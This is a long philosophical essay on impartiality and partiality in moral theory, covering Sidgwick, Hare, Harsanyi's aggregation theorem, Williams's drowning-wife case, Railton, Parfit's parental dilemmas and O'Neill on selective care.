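However, an egoist could grant that her happiness is no more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and ask why she should adopt that point of view rather than her own. Sidgwick could not refute her. He found it just as evident that a person should seek her own greatest good. He ended his book in despair over this conflict, which he called the dualism of practical reason.

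### Hare on changing places

In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare tried to derive a utilitarian conclusion from the meaning of moral words. Suppose I want to practise the trumpet at midnight and my neighbour wants to sleep. If I say that I ought to practise, Hare thinks I am prescribing the same thing for every situation with the same general features, including an imaginary one in which I am the person in bed, with her tastes and her need for sleep. Once I fully understand what that would be like, I will want the playing to stop in that situation as strongly as she wants it to stop now. So I have to weigh her preference against mine as though both were my own, and act on the stronger one. If I do the same for everyone affected, I end up satisfying preferences as much as possible overall.

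This argument has a gap. I want to play tonight, and I also want nobody to play in an imaginary case in which I am trying to sleep. These two wishes concern different situations, so they do not conflict. Hare can say that they conflict once I look for a single prescription to cover both cases. But I might already accept that people may make moderate noise in their own homes, even when I would be the one to suffer. Hare would treat this conviction as one more preference to weigh. He may be right that it should be treated this way, but that is a moral claim, and someone can reject it without misunderstanding the word "ought".

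Peter Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, grants that analysing the meanings of words cannot by itself compel us to become utilitarians, though he thinks Hare could supplement the analysis and reach the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept the theory as logically valid. Hare's method is still a good way to discover that we have not taken another person's interests seriously, such as a neighbour's need for sleep.

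### Whether evolution discredits partiality

De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012) that evolutionary theory can settle Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. People who cared most about themselves and their children tended to leave more descendants, which would explain why favouring ourselves and our children seems right to us, whether or not it is. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Such an argument undermines our justification for a belief by tracing the belief to a process unrelated to its truth, but leaves open whether it is true.

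De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not think natural selection can explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. They suggest that we inherited a general ability to reason because it helped our ancestors survive, and that this ability also lets us grasp moral truths that were of no use to them. As evidence, they cite thinkers from several religious and philosophical traditions who seem to have arrived at universal benevolence.

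Guy Kahane gives the main reply in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The principle that everyone's good matters equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people, and most utilitarians begin with the badness of suffering. But if natural selection explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane quotes Sharon Street, to whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding, on how few descendants a creature would leave if it relished the sensation of its bones breaking. So if an evolutionary origin discredits our belief in partiality, it also discredits our belief that pain is bad. The impartial principle might still apply to goods we did not evolve to want, such as the ascetic contemplation of deep truths, but hardly any utilitarian would welcome that.

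Suppose instead that we may go on believing that pain is bad because it still seems obvious when we think about it carefully. Then, for the same reason, a father may go on believing that he should save his own child. Kahane also considers the suggestion that we can feel the badness of pain. He replies that someone can know what a pain is like and still be wrong to think it bad. This would be a problem for Nagel too if he relied on debunking arguments, but he didn't need to. The utilitarians Kahane criticizes do need a debunking argument, and if it discredits partiality, it also discredits their own starting point.

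Egoism is also hard to debunk. Roger Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a paper that reuses the earlier one's title, points out that natural selection would favour people who cared about their relatives and gave some extra weight to themselves, not pure egoists or pure altruists. Egoism therefore escapes the debunking argument at least as easily as pure altruism does. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, goes further and argues that benevolence is open to debunking too.

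Crisp has nevertheless moved towards utilitarianism for a different reason. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no weight to whether a benefit is their own. He would doubt the first group's rationality more. He therefore thinks no reasonable person can deny that we have a reason to produce more happiness, *other things being equal*. This is plausible, but things such as desert, rights and family ties could still outweigh that reason, so a daughter outside the burning palace could accept the principle and still save her mother.

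### Harsanyi's two arguments for adding up

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took it for granted that one should add the goods of different people. The economist John Harsanyi tried to prove it using expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

"Utility" has a technical meaning in this theory. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.6. To find the utility of a gamble, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If your preferences between gambles satisfy the theory's axioms, you always prefer the gamble with the higher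 utility.

Harsanyi's first argument, from 1953, uses an imaginary impartial observer. She compares societies on the assumption that she has an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she follows expected utility theory, she will value a society of *n* people at

*(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n*

where *u₁* is the utility of living as the first person, and so on. She therefore prefers the society with the highest average utility. When the number of people is fixed, this is also the society with the highest total.

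The aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955, does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that expected utility theory holds for what is good for each individual, and also for what is morally better. The remaining assumption is called ex-ante Pareto, because people apply it before they know how a gamble will turn out:

*If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.*

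From these assumptions Harsanyi proved that the moral value of any prospect must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ*

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. We want to find *x*, the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where a coconut each scores 0 and a banana each scores 1. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's good is at stake, so moral value rises and falls with her utility. The moral value of giving her the apple and him a coconut is then her utility for apples multiplied by some weight. Likewise, the moral value of giving him the strawberry and her a coconut is his utility for strawberries multiplied by another weight.

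A coin toss could allocate the fruit in two ways. In the first lottery, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. In both lotteries, Ann has a half chance of an apple and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry, so the lotteries are equally good by ex-ante Pareto. The first is worth half of *x*, and the second is worth half the sum of the two weighted utilities, so *x* equals that sum.

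Someone who cares about inequality may object to that step of the proof, because the first lottery always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always gives one of them a coconut and the other something nicer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several philosophers accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for risky prospects. Others reject independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller for two people in equal pain, and it makes no moral difference which of them gets it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann, yet many people would think the coin toss fairer to Bob.

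Harsanyi's impartial observer is impartial from the start, since she has the same chance of being each person, and this gives everyone equal weight. But she must already be able to compare what it is like to be Ann with what it is like to be Bob. The aggregation theorem does not need such comparisons, so it does not establish that the weights are equal. A racist could weight white people's utilities ten times as heavily as everyone else's and still satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. To get utilitarianism from the theorem, we have to add both that people count equally and that their utilities are on a common scale.

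### Two policies and two people

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect only Maria and Joseph. Policy A gives Maria a utility of 16 and Joseph a utility of 1. Policy B gives each of them 8. Three ways of counting yield these results:

| Way of counting | Policy A | Policy B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as given | 16 + 1 = 17 | 8 + 8 = 16 | A |
| Joseph's utilities doubled | 16 + 2 = 18 | 8 + 16 = 24 | B |
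| Square roots of the original utilities | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66 | B |

If we double Joseph's utility figures, he still has the same preferences and would accept the same gambles, just as a room gets no warmer when we switch the thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so scores of 8 for both Joseph and Maria do not show that they are equally well off. To add their figures, we need a further reason to think that one of his units is worth one of hers.

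One might give everyone the same range, with 0 for the worst outcome they could face and 1 for the best. Maria's choice between two flavours of jam would then matter as much as Joseph's choice between agony and relief, even though the scale looks even-handed. In practice, people do compare other people's welfare, as you did when you judged that the stranger needed the painkiller more. They rely on facts about pain and illness and on what they know of human life, as well as on preferences between gambles. Such comparisons can be well founded, but people have to use judgement to make them before they can add up anyone's welfare.

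A further problem arises if Maria's and Joseph's true well-being equals the square root of their utility. Policy A then gives them 4 and 1 units of well-being, and policy B gives them about 2.83 each. B produces more total well-being, but A still has the higher sum of utilities, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights selects A. All the assumptions of his theorem can therefore be true even though the policy his formula selects produces less total well-being.

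This is the central point of the objection that Sen made to Harsanyi and John Weymark later formalised. Expected utility theory represents how people rank prospects, but on their view it does not show that an increase from 1 to 8 is seven times as large an increase in well-being as one from 1 to 2. As Weymark (2005) explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, they took the theory to be ordinal, representing only rankings, whereas utilitarianism needs a cardinal measure, which gives meaning to the size of a difference. Sen concluded that utilitarianism still needed an axiomatic derivation "despite Harsanyi's theorems" (quoted in Mongin 1994). Mongin and Pivato (2018) rightly keep this objection apart from the ethical ones, since a convinced utilitarian could still think that Harsanyi had failed to prove utilitarianism.

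Harsanyi's defenders can ask what it would mean for Maria's true well-being to be 4. In the square-root story, she would regard an even chance of 4 or nothing as just as good for her as a certain 2.83, though the gamble gives her only 2 on average. If that is the right way to judge what is good for her, perhaps we mislabelled her well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves similarly denies that "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning against which one could check the utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a different defence. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that fits Harsanyi's conditions, and show that anyone who meets those conditions must rank by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

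These replies make the theorem relevant to utilitarianism again, but they also make it somewhat less neutral. On Greaves's approach, we partly decide what a unit of well-being is when we adopt the scale. On Fleurbaey and Mongin's, we assume a utilitarian ranking at the start and still have to argue for equal weights.

### What equal weight leaves open

Someone who accepts that the original figures measure well-being correctly could also take square roots because, like Nagel, she gives some priority to the worse off. Her arithmetic would be the same as before, and she would choose policy B. Like the utilitarian, she would be impartial, because neither of their rankings would change if Maria and Joseph swapped places under each policy.

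People who agree to count everyone equally still have to choose how to combine what they count and, as the doubling of Joseph's figures showed, how to compare one person's gains with another's. Before they can do either, they have to decide what welfare is. For Bentham it was pleasure, and for Hare it was the satisfaction of preferences. These differ when a pianist would rather struggle with Beethoven and be miserable than give up and be content.

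They must also settle *whose* welfare counts. Sidgwick, like Bentham, included animals, and thought it arbitrary to stop at human beings. If the choices affect who will exist, the question of how to combine welfare comes up again. Suppose that policy B would also lead to the birth of a child with a utility of 4. The total would rise from 16 to 20, but the average would fall from 8 to 6.67. A classical utilitarian would welcome the child for her own sake, while someone who judged by the average would count her birth as a loss, even though both are impartial between the people concerned.

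### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians make a mistake earlier on, when they extend to all of society a principle of choice suitable for one person, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. Sidgwick's argument is a clear example, because it moves from combining the moments of one life to combining everyone's lives. If I have a painful filling to avoid a worse toothache, I get the benefit myself, but if the government chooses A over B, Joseph drops from 8 to 1 so that Maria can rise from 8 to 16, and nothing compensates him.

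The objection also applies to the impartial observer. From her position, A is an even gamble between 16 and 1, worth 8.5 on average, which is better than a certain 8. She might reasonably take the gamble and have no complaint if she lost. But the real Joseph never gambled. He has a utility of 1 under A, and the fact that an imaginary person would have taken the risk is little comfort to him.

Utilitarians can answer that they know Joseph isn't Maria, but don't think this affects how much his welfare matters. They can add that under B, Maria loses 8 compared with A so that Joseph can gain 7, and nothing compensates her either. So we can't choose between the policies by appealing only to the separateness of persons. A defender of B also has to say why Joseph's claim is stronger, presumably because he would otherwise be so badly off. Still, Rawls's point weakens Sidgwick's argument even if it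 does not refute his conclusion. The way I trade off my own pains and pleasures is a poor guide to what I may impose on Joseph unless someone gives a separate reason for treating the two cases alike.

Another answer, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that persons are less separate than they seem. Parfit came to think that being the same person over time consists only in connections between experiences, with no further fact such as a soul. Crisp quotes Parfit's description of feeling imprisoned in a glass tunnel until he changed his mind, after which his life seemed less different from other people's. But if lives are less unified, the comparison with the dentist is weaker too. If the person who will enjoy my healthy teeth is only loosely connected to me, perhaps I have less reason to endure the filling for her sake. One could conclude that fairness matters within lives as well as between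 them.

### A substantive view that could still be correct

The best utilitarian reply is to stop claiming neutrality. Like the examiner with her view of what makes a good essay, a utilitarian can admit that she has taken a position on welfare and on how to combine different people's welfare, and still maintain that it is the correct position for an impartial person to take. Her critics can't object merely that she chose this position over others, since they chose theirs too.

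This seems right, and Sidgwick, who knew that impartiality alone did not determine which rules to apply, could have accepted it. But a utilitarian who makes this reply can no longer accuse the supporter of policy B of bias. She has to argue that gains to the badly off do not matter more, or that the figures already reflect how much those gains matter. She also cannot dismiss the daughter who saves her mother merely by pointing to the word "my", because the daughter may be following a rule that an impartial judge would approve and some utilitarians recommend for its results.

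In Godwin's fire, someone also has to estimate how much good *Telemachus* will do and how much the chambermaid's life is worth to her and to others. Godwin, who wrote books for a living, thought it obvious that the author should be saved. He may have been right, but he sounds a little like Hooker's judge who admires songwriters above everyone else. He says what the chambermaid should have thought about her own death without considering what she might have known about her life that he did not.

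## Saving one's own spouse or child: when partiality is justified

Godwin weighted the choice in his fire example by making Fénelon a great benefactor. The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a simpler rescue, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, but not both. Almost everyone thinks he may save his wife, and most people think he should. Philosophers disagree about why, and their answers affect how far he may favour her in less dramatic situations, or favour people who merely share his nationality.

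Williams was responding to philosophers who try to show that an impartial morality would permit the rescue, for instance because anyone could accept a rule that lets people save their spouses. He thought a husband who consulted such a rule would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife, without also thinking that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

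### What is wrong with the extra thought

Williams's remark could be about the husband's motive, about how he can justify himself, or about what makes the rescue right.

If the remark is about motive, it concerns what the man is thinking when he acts. A loving husband sees that his wife is in danger and jumps in, but it is less clear what else he may notice. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes the philosopher Troy Jollimore, who thinks the danger to his wife should drive everything else from the husband's mind, and Raja Halwani, who replies that this sounds terrible. Halwani seems right, because if the man could reach his wife only by pulling a child off a raft, he should notice the child. But he can be alert to such things without stopping to go through the rules.

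Suppose the stranger's brother asks the husband afterwards why he chose as he did. If Williams's remark is about justification, "she's my wife" is a complete answer, and the husband owes the brother no defence in impartial terms. Williams leaned towards this view when he suggested that some situations may be beyond justification. But the brother has lost someone who may have mattered to him just as much, so he could reasonably expect the husband to add that he would have accepted the same answer if their positions had been reversed. The husband can say this without having thought of it before he jumped.

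A person's justification for an act may also differ from what makes the act right. A patient may be justified in taking a pill because her doctor prescribed it, although the pill is good for her because of chemistry she knows nothing about. In the same way, "she's my wife" might be all the justification the husband needs, although the rescue is right because loyal marriages do a great deal of good. Someone who reads Williams's remark as a claim about rightness thinks instead that the marriage itself makes the rescue right, whatever good marriages do in general. This is the boldest of the three claims, and we can't establish it just by describing what a good husband would think, because he, like the patient, may not know what makes his act right.

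### Jim and the captives

Williams had already made a broader complaint about impartial theories in *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He imagined Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America and comes across twenty captives tied up against a wall. An army captain is about to have them shot as a warning to anti-government protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them, and will let the others go if he accepts. Otherwise, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

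A utilitarian thinks it obvious that Jim should shoot one captive. Williams supposes that this is probably right, but he doesn't find it obvious, and he objects to the utilitarian's reasoning. On the utilitarian view, Jim is as responsible for what he knowingly fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams calls this negative responsibility and regards it as an extreme form of impartiality. Most impartial people would agree that "it's me" is no reason to benefit me rather than someone else. The utilitarian adds that "it's me" is equally irrelevant to who *produces* the benefit or harm, so it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. Williams thinks this ignores Pedro's own intentions. If Jim refuses, he gives Pedro an opportunity to shoot but does not make him do it.

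Williams argues that a utilitarian cannot adequately account for Jim's horror by counting his distress as a harm. One man's bad feelings weigh very little against nineteen lives. And if shooting the captive is right before anyone counts the distress, then the distress is irrational by utilitarian standards, and there is a strong case for ignoring it. A utilitarian who counted irrational discomfort would also have to count a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the sight of a small, harmless racial minority. If the majority were large enough, this could justify removing the minority. Williams thinks Jim's horror expresses his belief that killing the man would be wrong, so it is a mistake to treat it as just an unpleasant experience, like a headache. If Jim came to see it merely as a nuisance, he would lose touch with his own moral convictions.

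In another of Williams's examples, George is a chemist who badly needs work to support his young family. He could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it and speed up the research. A utilitarian would advise George to accept. Williams disagrees, because he finds it absurd to expect a man to give up a commitment he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do. This expectation would turn George into a "channel" between everyone's projects and the best overall result. Williams calls it an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the convictions he takes most seriously.

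This explains well why George might reasonably refuse. But bad people can have integrity in this sense too. A man may have built his life around keeping black families out of his town, and we would want him to give up that commitment, however lost he felt without it. Williams also doesn't say how much harm to other people a person's commitments can justify, or why the distinction between one's own projects and other people's seems to matter less in Jim's case than in George's. A plausible answer is that if Jim refuses, nineteen identifiable people he could have saved will die, while George's refusal would only make it somewhat more likely that weapons would one day harm somebody. If so, Jim's integrity does give him a reason to refuse, but the captives have a stronger claim on him.

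### Railton's husband

Many utilitarians have never wanted people to think like utilitarians all the time. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we rely on fairly simple principles and feelings we acquired growing up, such as loyalty to our families. At the critical level, we use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles and feelings people should have, and what to do when they conflict. Hare thought critical thinking would favour strong parental love, because if mothers cared equally for all children, children would probably be worse looked after than they are now. He would therefore have approved of the husband who jumps in to save his wife without calculating.

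Railton (1984) described such a person, the "sophisticated consequentialist", in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, explains that this person is committed to leading the life that does most good but is not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, whose wife Linda lives in another city. One week she seems low, and he pays for an extra trip to see her, although a charity could have used the fare to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan goes because Linda is unhappy, not to improve the world. But he would change his ways if he came to think they were morally indefensible, for example because they did more harm than good.

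Railton accepts that Juan may have acted wrongly by making the trip, since the well might have done more good. But if Juan had been the kind of man who would send the money to the charity, he would have been less devoted to Linda and might have done less good over his whole life. So he may have the character he ought to have, even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

This is a good answer to Williams if his complaint was about motive, because Juan doesn't have the extra thought. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the trouble lies in the disposition that governs Juan's relationship, not only in his motives within it. Everyone's love has some conditions. Most husbands would leave a wife who committed murder, and she could hardly complain that her husband had never loved her. But Linda might be hurt to learn Juan's terms for staying with her, and her complaint would be that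 his condition was the wrong one. If he applied his standard strictly, he would have to become less devoted to her as soon as he found another way of living that did slightly more good.

If Williams's remark was about justification, Railton has only a partial answer. Juan can tell the villagers that people do more good in the long run when they are devoted to their spouses. An outsider could at least accept this kind of reason, though people without water may want evidence for it. But someone who thinks "she's my wife" is enough will say that the long-run good is beside the point.

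Railton disagrees with Williams's more radical followers about what makes an act right. For him, the trip is right or wrong because of its results, and Juan's marriage matters only in so far as it affects them. In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire call a theory alienating if accepting it inhibits people from participating properly in an ideal such as friendship or integrity. Many ideals involve some non-consequentialist behaviour. If these ideals have genuine authority over us, they are counterexamples to consequentialism unless consequentialists can explain that authority or explain it away, and changing what Juan thinks about on the train does neither.

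*The Alienation Objection* also considers whether a utilitarian can care about particular people directly. The husband would then care about his wife for her own sake, not because her survival would add to a total. This view improves on the usual caricature of utilitarians, but it also implies that he should care about the stranger in the same way, so it doesn't explain why he should save his wife rather than the stranger.

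### Projects, relationships and persons

Anyone who rejects the utilitarian explanation of why the husband may prefer his wife needs a better one that does not also allow him to prefer white people. Philosophers have mainly based their explanations on his projects, the relationship, or his wife herself.

Williams thought that people's deepest projects and attachments give them a reason to go on living at all, so morality cannot reasonably expect people to drop them whenever that would be impartially better. Nagel's pianist had a similar reason to practise her sonatas. On this view, the husband may save his wife because his life is bound up with hers. But our projects don't match our duties. A father who has never taken any interest in his daughter still ought to pull her out of the water, while a racist might devote his whole life to advancing his race. A defender of this view can say that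 only decent projects count, but then he needs a standard other than projects for judging which are decent.

Samuel Scheffler argued that relationships themselves give people reasons. To value a friendship for its own sake is partly to see your friend's needs as giving you reasons to help that other people's needs do not. This seems true, but a member of a white supremacist brotherhood also values his ties to the other members and thinks they give him reasons. So we need to know which relationships are worth valuing in this way.

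Niko Kolodny tried to justify partiality by appealing to what happens within a relationship. If a stranger helps you once, you have some reason to be grateful and to help her in return. If two people have looked after each other for twenty years, their shared history gives each of them a similar but deeper reason. Two people who merely have the same skin colour have no history together, so this argument does not support racial favouritism. It gives limited support to some national favouritism, since people who pay into the same pension fund may have a reason to protect one another's pensions first. That reason also covers an immigrant who pays in, but not a foreigner who merely has the same ancestors.

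A newborn is a harder case for Kolodny because her parents have hardly any history with her. He wrote separately about parents and children. If he explains the parents' duties by their biological connection to her, a racist may say that he too feels a biological connection with members of his race. Kolodny could reply that the parents brought this baby into the world and that she depends on them, but that would not cover a grandmother who had no part in the decision to have the baby.

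Simon Keller, in *Partiality* (2013), argued that both of these approaches misidentify the husband's reason for saving his wife. The husband acts for her sake, not for the sake of his projects or his marriage, so Keller thinks the reason comes from the value of the particular person. This fits our experience of love better than the alternatives do, but the stranger is just as valuable. Keller replies that the relationship enables the wife's value to give her husband a special reason, although it is not itself the reason. He then has to say which relationships can do this, because a man who saves white children first could claim that he is responding to the value of each child and that sharing their race enables him to do so.

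We can combine the last two views by saying that the relationship explains why this man has a special reason to save his wife, and that he acts for her sake. Racial favouritism is then excluded mainly by Kolodny's account of shared history. That account would not exclude partiality within a criminal gang, whose members may have looked after one another for years, but they can have reasons to be loyal to one another without being entitled to rob anyone else.

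Cottingham sees nothing wrong with a businessman who makes his nephew a director of the firm he built. But a pope who makes his nephew a cardinal is different, because he controls that position in trust for the Church. He is no more entitled to give it to his nephew than to give somebody else's cream to his own cat. This explains why public officials should not favour their relatives or their race. It doesn't explain why it would be wrong for a private employer to use his own money to hire only white people. To explain that, we have to consider how such hiring affects the people he excludes, especially if many other employers do the same.

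People are also bad at noticing when their loyalties have gone too far. In *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, Axtell takes up the Confucian scholar Tu Wei-ming's picture of a person at the centre of widening circles. Someone who learns to care for her family has gone beyond egoism, but she is guilty of nepotism if she stops there, and of ethnocentrism if she stops at her own people. Axtell cites the philosopher Peter Goldie's observation that a parent's special kindness to one child can be a virtue or a vice, depending on how the parent treats everyone else. Axtell adds that people with parochial attitudes seldom see them as biases. This gives the husband a reason to distrust his sense of whom he may favour, though it doesn't show that he should stop favouring his wife.

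### Two parents and two children

Most people think that parents should give priority to their own children, within limits. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that a parent shouldn't save their child from a bruise if they could save a stranger's life instead, but should save their child from some harm even if a stranger will then suffer a somewhat greater one. He then shows that if everyone successfully follows this morality, they can all do worse by its own standards.

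In one of Parfit's cases, two parents who cannot communicate must each choose whether to benefit their own child or to benefit the other's child somewhat more. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that Helen and Omar can each give their own child a benefit of 5 or the other's child a benefit of 8:

| | Omar helps his own child | Omar helps Helen's child |
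|---|---|---|
| Helen helps her own child | Helen's child 5, Omar's child 5 | Helen's child 13, Omar's child 0 |
| Helen helps Omar's child | Helen's child 0, Omar's child 13 | Helen's child 8, Omar's child 8 |

Whatever Omar does, Helen's child gets 5 more if she favours her own child, and the same is true of Omar and his child. But if both parents favour their own, each child gets 5, and if neither does, each child gets 8.

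Parfit objects that Helen and Omar each do worse by their own moral aims. Helen's aim is that her child should do well, and Omar's is that his should. Because both successfully pursue their aims, both aims are worse achieved. Unlike a utilitarian's complaint that a total of 10 is worse than a total of 16, this objection doesn't depend on adding up the benefits. Parfit calls a theory with this result directly collectively self-defeating. By his definition, quoted in Adams (1989), it is certain that if we all successfully follow such a theory, the aims it gives each of us will be worse achieved than if none of us had. The objection still applies if Helen thinks it important to care for her child herself. In another of Parfit's cases, each parent can either gain the means to help their own child or give the other parent the means to help theirs more. If both choose the first option, each can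 do less for their own child than if both had chosen the second.

Helen may not need to worry about this. Egoists face the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. They can reply that egoism is only a theory of what it is rational for each individual to do. Parfit thinks that believers in common-sense morality cannot make the same reply, because nearly everyone regards morality as an answer to how we should *all* act. He also points out that if Helen and Omar could talk, each ought, by their own standards, to promise not to favour their own child if the other promised the same. Making this promise would be the best thing either could do for their own child.

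Helen could object that without a promise she can't be sure what Omar will do, and that her child will get nothing if only she is generous. Parfit allows for this, since he thinks she should stop giving priority to her own child only if she believes enough other people will too. Suppose ten parents can each spend some money on their own child, for a benefit of 5, or give it to a village clinic, for a benefit of 0.8 to each of the ten children. If nobody gives, each child gets 5, and if everybody gives, each gets 8. With six contributors, the contributors' children get only 4.8 each. With seven, they get 5.6, which is more than if nobody had contributed. Parfit would therefore say that a parent ought to contribute if she expects at least seven contributors, including herself. Love alone would not lead her to contribute, because her own child would always get 4.2 more if she kept the money.

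This is a strong argument for revising common-sense morality, and parents already accept something like it when they pay taxes for schools. But it doesn't challenge most partiality. Parfit says it applies only when favouring our own people is worse for *each* of us by our own standards. He doesn't think it shows that everybody should always promote everyone's aims equally. Most people might do better in a world where everyone did that, but the rich, who have attendants of their own, might not. The husband whose wife is drowning beside a stranger is not in Helen's position either, because nobody else is giving up anything for his wife. But if two men were each much closer to the other's wife, each should probably save the nearer woman if he could count on the other to do the same.

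Parfit imagines two parents, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive instead of six. Even so, the parents might not be able to bring themselves to save the other's children. Parfit thinks it would be better on the whole for parents to keep the kind of love that may make this unavoidable, despite such losses. He does not excuse governments in the same way. He thinks they ought to be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country concerned.

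### Gerard and the camp guard

People often worry that partial moralities would leave those with nothing to offer unprotected. Helen has a reason to help Omar's child because Omar can help hers, but Gerard, the drunk who likes kicking people's heads in, may have nothing to offer anybody. Respect for every human being seems to require an impartial point of view, but Cottingham argues that impartiality is neither necessary nor sufficient for such respect.

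Cottingham shows fairly easily that impartiality is not sufficient. An impartial spectator who wanted to promote the highest human achievements might decide that people like Gerard should be enslaved or even killed. A defender of impartiality can reply that she means equal concern for each person. That would protect Gerard, but Cottingham doubts that she can derive that concern from detachment alone.

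To show that an impartial perspective is not necessary, Cottingham starts from what makes a person's own life go well. He draws on Hume's view that kindness and honesty bring peace of mind, and Aristotle's that the virtues are linked. Perhaps true friendship cannot flourish among people who habitually use others as mere means, and perhaps nobody who is mean to the people she meets every day can be truly generous. If so, a person who wants to be a good friend and parent has reason to become someone who respects strangers too.

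Cottingham himself raises the obvious counterexample of a concentration camp guard who finishes work at five and goes home to his family, where he is affectionate and generous. He replies that the guard only imitates virtue, because virtues are deep habits of feeling as well as action. He argues that a man who can do that work all day must have stunted feelings, which leaves him less fulfilled. Cottingham admits that his argument is not conclusive, and that Aristotle accepted slavery.

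Cottingham's reply may be true of the guard, but it is less convincing about ordinary people. Plenty of devoted parents are more or less indifferent to foreigners, and their children don't seem to suffer for it. If Cottingham insists that these parents lack *true* generosity, he risks making his claim true by definition. His reason is also somewhat odd. A guard ought to stop beating prisoners because he is hurting them, and one who stopped because it was bad for his capacity for friendship would have one thought too many.

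Cottingham also hopes that people who build meaningful lives will come to see the importance of leaving others room to do the same. This is more promising, and it doesn't depend on a cosmic spectator. But a person who reasons this way has noticed that other people's lives matter to them as hers matters to her, and has concluded that she should give them some of the freedom she wants for herself. That is already a modest form of impartiality, and she can accept it while still saving her own husband first. Cottingham therefore seems right that respect for all does not require us to view the world from outside it, but he has not shown that we could do without seeing ourselves as one person among others.

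## One carer and many people in need: O'Neill on selective care

Suppose a volunteer called Ruth has eight hours to spare and a list of forty people who can't manage alone. Each of them needs two hours of help today with washing, eating and a clean dressing. If Ruth divides her time equally, they get twelve minutes each, which is long enough to take off an old dressing but not to put on a new one. If she chooses four people, she can help them properly, but the other thirty-six get nothing. None of the forty is a friend or relative, so she doesn't have the kind of reason to favour one of them that a husband has to save his wife.

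Ruth would look impartial if she gave all forty people equal shares, but she would meet nobody's need. She could choose four people and help them, though she might then seem to favour them. Choosing need not be partial by Gert's definition, since she could draw names from a hat, and then it would make no difference to her who benefited. But few carers draw lots, and doing so would be foolish if one of the forty were bleeding. In *Towards Justice and Virtue*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (1996) defended a view on which Ruth can be just to all forty people while caring for only some of them.

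### Injury and indifference

O'Neill takes from Kant the test that when people share a world, their most basic principles must be ones that all of them *could* adopt. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, O'Neill (1989) applied this test to deception. A person can live by deceiving others as long as most people are honest, but if everyone did it, nobody would trust anybody and lying would no longer work. Coercion also fails the test, because its victims cannot, while they are victims, act on the principle that their coercers act on.

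Times Higher Education's *Of love, torture, sympathy and very* (1997), a review of the 1996 book, explains that O'Neill bases justice on rejecting injury, direct or indirect, and the virtues on rejecting indifference and neglect. Her case against indifference is that people can lose the ability to act even if nobody injures them. If no one visits the forty people on Ruth's list, they will soon be unable to do much. Since everyone depends on help at some time, nobody with plans of her own can coherently want everyone to be indifferent. This applies even to a tough-minded man who would rather give no help and get none, because he would not have grown up if the adults around him had shared his principle.

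Ruth's duty not to injure people is much wider than her duty to help them. If she rejects the idea that she may injure some people, then she must injure nobody, whereas rejecting the idea that she need not help anyone means only that she must help somebody. She can also go all day without deceiving any of the forty people, and this takes no time, but caring for one person takes two of her eight hours.

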